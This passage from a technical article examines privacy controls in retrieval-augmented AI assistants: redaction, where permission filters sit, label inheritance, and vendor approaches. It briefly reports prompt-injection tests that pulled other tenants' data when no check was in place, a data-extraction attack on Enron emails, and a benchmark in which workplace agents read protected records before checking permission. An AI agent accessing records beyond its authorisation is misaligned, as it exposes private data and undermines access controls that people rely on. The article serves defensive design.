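Measured answer quality suffers little, at least with the best version, which first answers the question internally and then looks for the text that supports the answer. On two sets of questions, a language model judged 95% and 89% of its replies correct, compared with 94% and 86% for ordinary retrieval. In direct comparisons between answers, it did better on the first set and slightly worse on the second. However, the results depend heavily on the choice of highlighter. A small model trained to pick out very short answers did poorly, and retraining it to return whole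 passages improved the results significantly. The best version also needs three calls to a language model for each question, while ordinary retrieval needs one.

These results are much better than LeakDojo's loss of faithfulness would suggest, even though both systems extract spans. The tests differ in their questions, models and measures, so the reason is uncertain. One plausible factor is that LeakDojo's extractor processed text one piece at a time, while the best highlighter first generated an answer from all the documents and then selected spans to support it.

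### Redacting names before or after the answer

An operator can redact documents before storing them or redact the finished answer, but only the first keeps identifiers from the model. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared the two in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, using 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. They tried deleting identifiers, replacing them with labels such as "person", replacing them with invented details, and altering the wording at random with three methods based on differential privacy.

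Privacy and usefulness both depended on where the text was redacted. Labels and one random method, which swaps individual words, preserved the content of summaries best. Methods in which a language model rewrites the text, including filling in invented names, did considerably more damage. The simpler methods generally balanced privacy and usefulness better than those based on differential privacy.

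Redaction probably makes documents harder to find, but the experiment could not measure this because the researchers told the system which document to fetch for each question. In a real index, the embedding model turns the redacted text into a vector, and a passage without its names may no longer match a question that contains them. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) treats this as the main problem. It selects which identifiers to redact by ranking how much each reveals and how much the search and the answer depend on it. It reports privacy comparable to full redaction, while the search finds 9% to 60% more of the relevant passages. Keller's name is easy to remove from minutes about parental leave, but harder to remove from a file on her return to work, where it is the most private detail and she is the subject of the document.

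The details left after redaction may be enough to identify someone. Bodea and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the novelist Toni Morrison. The redacted version hides her name and the state where she was born but still describes a famous novelist and editor from Lorain, and many readers would recognize her from that description.

Redaction before storage also hides the removed details from every user. The personnel manager who has to arrange cover for Keller needs the name and date that the software removed, but can't get them from an index that holds only the redacted minutes.

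## Checking permissions before or after retrieval

An index of redacted minutes fails the personnel manager because it treats every reader alike. A permission filter distinguishes between readers. It looks up who is asking, compares that with a record of who may read each document, and drops the passages this person may not see. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule roughly as follows:

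retrieved passages = {d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here u is the user, P is the access policy and θ is a minimum relevance score. The second condition depends on the user's identity, which R(q, D) did not include. The manager can therefore get Keller's return date from the same index in which a colleague in sales cannot see it.

The formula allows the system to apply P before the search, after ranking but before it builds the prompt, or after the model has written an answer.

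### One question and three placements

Suppose an employee in sales asks how to arrange a phased return after sick leave, and the system passes five passages to the model. Without permission checks, these ten passages would rank highest.

| Rank | Passage | May this employee read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handbook: phased returns | Yes |
| 2 | Personnel minutes: Maria Keller's return in May | No |
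| 3 | Personnel file: another colleague's return plan | No |
| 4 | Handbook: pay during a phased return | Yes |
| 5 | Letter from the company doctor about a colleague | No |
| 6 | Handbook: who approves reduced hours | Yes |
| 7 | Personnel minutes: cover for absent staff | No |
| 8 | Handbook: medical certificates | Yes |
| 9 | Handbook: holiday earned on reduced hours | Yes |
| 10 | Personnel file: a warning about absences | No |

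Three of the best five are off limits. The result depends on where the filter is.

| Placement | What the model sees | What the user sees | Useful passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 | A full answer from the handbook | 5 |
| After ranking, before the prompt | 1 and 4 | An answer that omits who approves the hours | 2 |
| After generation | 1 to 5 | The model's answer, minus whatever the filter recognises as forbidden | 2 |

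The first two placements protect Keller equally well from the answering model. The second gives a less detailed answer, but here the operator can fix that by fetching ten candidates instead of five, since exactly five of the ten are permitted.

Filtering after generation is much weaker. The model has already read three colleagues' medical details, and as Sibo Liu points out in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), redacting the response can't undo that. Filtering answers is also harder than filtering passages, because it requires working out which document a reworded sentence came from rather than just checking a label. The output guard in the October 2026 testbed stopped long runs of copied text but still let through 48.3% of the hidden facts.

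### How many passages a late filter leaves

If the system checks permissions after retrieval, it has to fetch about k ÷ f candidates to keep k passages, where f is the share of candidates the user may read. For an employee who may read 1% of a collection, the system has to fetch about 500 candidates to keep five, if permission is unrelated to relevance.

Arceo and Narsing measured this effect with a database that can filter only after the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed. Recall@5 is the share of the relevant passages that appear in the final five.

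| Passages in the collection | Recall@5 with the filter after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden passage got through at any collection size, but at 50,000 the search had become useless. The same paper reports that databases that apply the filter during the search keep recall at 1.000 throughout. The decline in recall from filtering after the search is probably close to a worst case. Recall fell in exact proportion to the growth of the collection, as though the search could hardly distinguish the user's documents from everyone else's. A related test in the paper used artificial vectors that made different departments' documents about 95% similar, whereas real departments mostly write about different things.

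Sibo Liu found that filtering after ranking did not reduce recall. The study tested an assistant that remembers conversations with several people, using 10,000 synthetic histories. Recall@5 was 0.972 whether the system checked permissions before ranking or ranked first and then removed forbidden items from the top 20. The two results are compatible because each history in the main comparison had only eight competing facts about other people, too few to fill 20 places. In a collection of 50,000 passages, other people's documents can fill any reasonable candidate list.

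With no permission check, 82% of the contexts in that study contained forbidden information, and recall was only 0.674 because facts about other people displaced permitted ones. A permission filter can therefore improve ordinary answers as well as protect privacy.

### What the published leakage rates measure

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that checking permissions after retrieval is far riskier than checking them before. They cite a 2026 paper by Rohith Namboothiri in which systems that checked afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries.

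The survey doesn't specify who or what received that text. If the filter successfully removes forbidden passages before the prompt is built, neither the answering model nor the user sees them. But Namboothiri defines "authorization-first retrieval" as requiring permission before a passage can enter the list of candidates, and Sibo Liu summarises the argument as requiring the check to come before any learned component. By that standard, a passage might count as exposed once a reranker has processed it. The 86.1% could refer to such exposures or to text that reached the answering model. Either way, it doesn't show that users received private text in 86.1% of cases.

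Sending forbidden passages to a reranker can be a breach even if the user never sees them. Some operators use another company's reranker, and if they filter only after reranking, that company receives the forbidden passages. Logs of candidate passages create a similar problem.

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect of a permission check more clearly. They built a system for three invented tenants, meaning groups that share software but must not see each other's data. The tenants were finance, engineering and legal departments with 100 documents each. They then sent 300 requests in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the requests retrieved at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did.

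The high figure is unsurprising, since the requests asked for documents that were in the index and the search found them. In a more informative test with 90 prompt injections, 62% or 80% of them retrieved another department's data without the check, depending on where the control software ran. With the check, none did, because the filter uses the user's identity and the document's label, which the wording of a request cannot change. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a process in which the model took several seconds. It has to run on the operator's server, since a user who controls the software that makes the check can skip it.

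### Row-level security

The survey also says that *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) found a drop in leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero. Budigi and Sirigiri stored 50,000 documents for 20 tenants in a PostgreSQL database and compared two designs. The first kept vectors and permissions in separate tables and combined the results in application code. The second searched and filtered in a single database query.

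A rate of 0.2% over 1,000 queries is two leaks. Budigi and Sirigiri produced them by simulating bugs in the application's filter, so the rate depends on how they set up the simulation and doesn't measure how often real filters fail. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The better argument for the second design is that it has fewer places where a bug could occur.

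They call the second design row-level filtering and say that nobody can forget the filter. But a developer has to write the tenant and user conditions by hand in the WHERE clause of the query they print, and a developer who leaves them out gets every tenant's documents.

Row-level security in the strict sense closes this gap. An administrator attaches a rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query, including badly written ones. The exception is software that connects as the table's owner, which bypasses the rule by default, and it is easy to set up the connection this way by mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension for vector search, inherits these rules unchanged. Other vector stores separate tenants into namespaces or partitions, which suit a service with many customers but work less well inside a company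 where each folder has its own readers.

Even a correct permission rule over a shared index can leak information indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes earlier work in which response times or ranking statistics revealed whether hidden records contained particular words.

### Labels that passages inherit

A permission filter relies on each passage having the right labels. In the design by Arceo and Narsing, software attaches the owner's details when it adds a document to the index, and every passage inherits them. This works well when the same people are allowed to read everything in the document.

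All staff need the new notice period for parental leave in the personnel minutes, but only the personnel team should see Keller's diagnosis. If the whole file has one permission label, the operator must either hide the notice period from other staff or show them the diagnosis. For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the person or thing a question concerns, the business area and the individual field, so that software could mask a "diagnosis" field and return the rest. Minutes have no fields, so someone would have to split them and label each part. A system that searches small passages but passes on the larger ones around them would then need a second check on the larger text.

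Summaries and graph entries raise a related problem because they may combine several sources. Sibo Liu proposes keeping a separate version for each group of readers or, if the text can't be divided, showing it only to people who may read every source. If one file is open to Keller's manager and the personnel team, and another to the manager and the sales team, only the manager may read a summary of both. If the sources are unknown, the system doesn't create the summary. Requiring access to every source is strict, but it withholds less than banning mixed summaries. In eight test cases, all remained available to someone under this rule, and none did under a ban. GraphRAG's entry for Keller, compiled from every document that mentions her, would need the same treatment.

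Labels also go out of date. If the manager moves the minutes to a restricted folder on Monday morning and the index copies permissions overnight, the assistant will treat the minutes as open all day. In a talk at the OSS Finance Forum, Evan Corkrean (2026) recommended storing only the source document's identifier with each passage and looking up the current permissions when a question arrives. That removes the delay but adds a lookup to every question.

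When a document has no permission label, the operator must decide whether the filter lets it through or blocks it by default. Liu and colleagues tested the permissive default in their October 2026 testbed. With complete labels, the filter blocked the unauthorised documents. When they removed 12.5% of the labels, verbatim copying returned at a rate of 9.4% to 12.5%. These percentages fit a set of 64 protected documents with eight labels missing. If that is right, the models copied from six to eight of the eight exposed documents, so the filter failed to protect most or all of the unlabelled documents despite its overall success.

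Blocking unlabelled documents avoids this, but it also hides any harmless handbook page that lacks a label. An operator who gets complaints about missing answers will be tempted to allow unlabelled documents by default. Wrong labels are harder to catch than missing ones, because no default applies to them. The survey cites a test of graph-based retrieval in which the defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were randomly wrong.

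The filter doesn't protect the minutes, wherever it is placed, if they are in a folder open to all staff. An assistant makes this mistake more serious because a question about sick leave may be enough to reveal the note, which an employee could previously have found only by opening the folder and reading the file.

### Rules applied by software or by a model

Some systems use a language model to decide who may see what, which avoids labelling but makes errors more likely. Liu and colleagues cite one such filter, ARBITER, which inferred permissions from users' roles. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter caught only 74% of confidential company questions when users didn't name the project.

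Agents that choose their own searches can read a record before checking whether they are allowed to, and even a correct check afterward is too late to protect privacy. *DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026), a benchmark of workplace agents, found that they sometimes did this with protected records. When given a checklist of what to verify, every model scored at least 97.2% on these tasks, so the models could apply the rule but didn't reliably do so before reading.

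*Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a fixed gate in the retrieval path. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable person, never reads the text of the request, and grants or denies access before the model receives any data. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also keeps the decision outside the model, but suggests AI could help people draft and review the policies. This division seems sensible, since a person can correct a bad draft before it affects anyone.

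### What vendors recommend

Microsoft promises that Copilot retrieves only content the current user may access. Vendors of components for building such systems say more about whether to check permissions before or after retrieval, but they disagree.

Descope, which sells identity software, argues that filtering before the search doesn't work at scale on the usual vector databases, and that checking permissions afterwards is the best solution. Pinecone's *RAG with Access Control* shows developers how to check both before and after retrieval using SpiceDB, a permission system. SpiceDB follows the model of Zanzibar, Google's authorisation system, which stores relationships, such as who belongs to a team and which folders that team may read, and derives permissions from them. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* offers document-level checks that work with any vector database.

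Descope's technical concern is valid, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Limiting a search in advance to documents the user may read requires a list of those documents, which in a large company can be long and change daily. Filters can also disrupt the shortcuts that large vector indexes use to avoid comparing every vector. Arceo and Narsing still recommend filtering during the search, but their test filtered by tenant, a simple label that a database can check with little computation.

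Corkrean's proposal combines the two approaches. A fast filter first narrows the search to the user's organisation, and a live check then tests each remaining candidate before it enters the prompt. The first filter raises f in the earlier formula, which keeps k ÷ f small. If the user may read half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough to supply five passages. This looks like the best default for a company with complicated permissions, provided any outside reranker runs after the live check.

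### Answers that several people read

The checks described so far concern the person who asks, but in a shared channel others read the answer too. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* warns that systems check permissions at retrieval but not when they show the output to several people. If the personnel manager asks for Keller's return date in a channel that includes the sales team, the manager passes every check and the whole team learns the date.

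Sibo Liu's system uses an item only if everyone present may read it. If the system can't identify someone, it uses only public items. The manager would then get no answer in the shared channel and would have to ask again in private. The rule depends on knowing who is present, and it can't account for people who join the channel later and read earlier messages.

### Users who may read everything

A permission filter cannot stop a subscriber from copying a licensed database. The licence covers every document, so P(u, d) is "permit" for each one, and the formula reduces to an ordinary search. The strongest attack in the LeakDojo tests collected about 883 Enron emails in 200 requests. If the attacker had held a licence to read the collection, even a perfect filter would have let all those emails through.

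The filter checks one document at a time, but the licence forbids copying the collection as a whole, so no single retrieval breaks the rule. To detect the copying, an operator would have to track how many different passages each account has received over weeks or months, and then decide how many an honest researcher might need.
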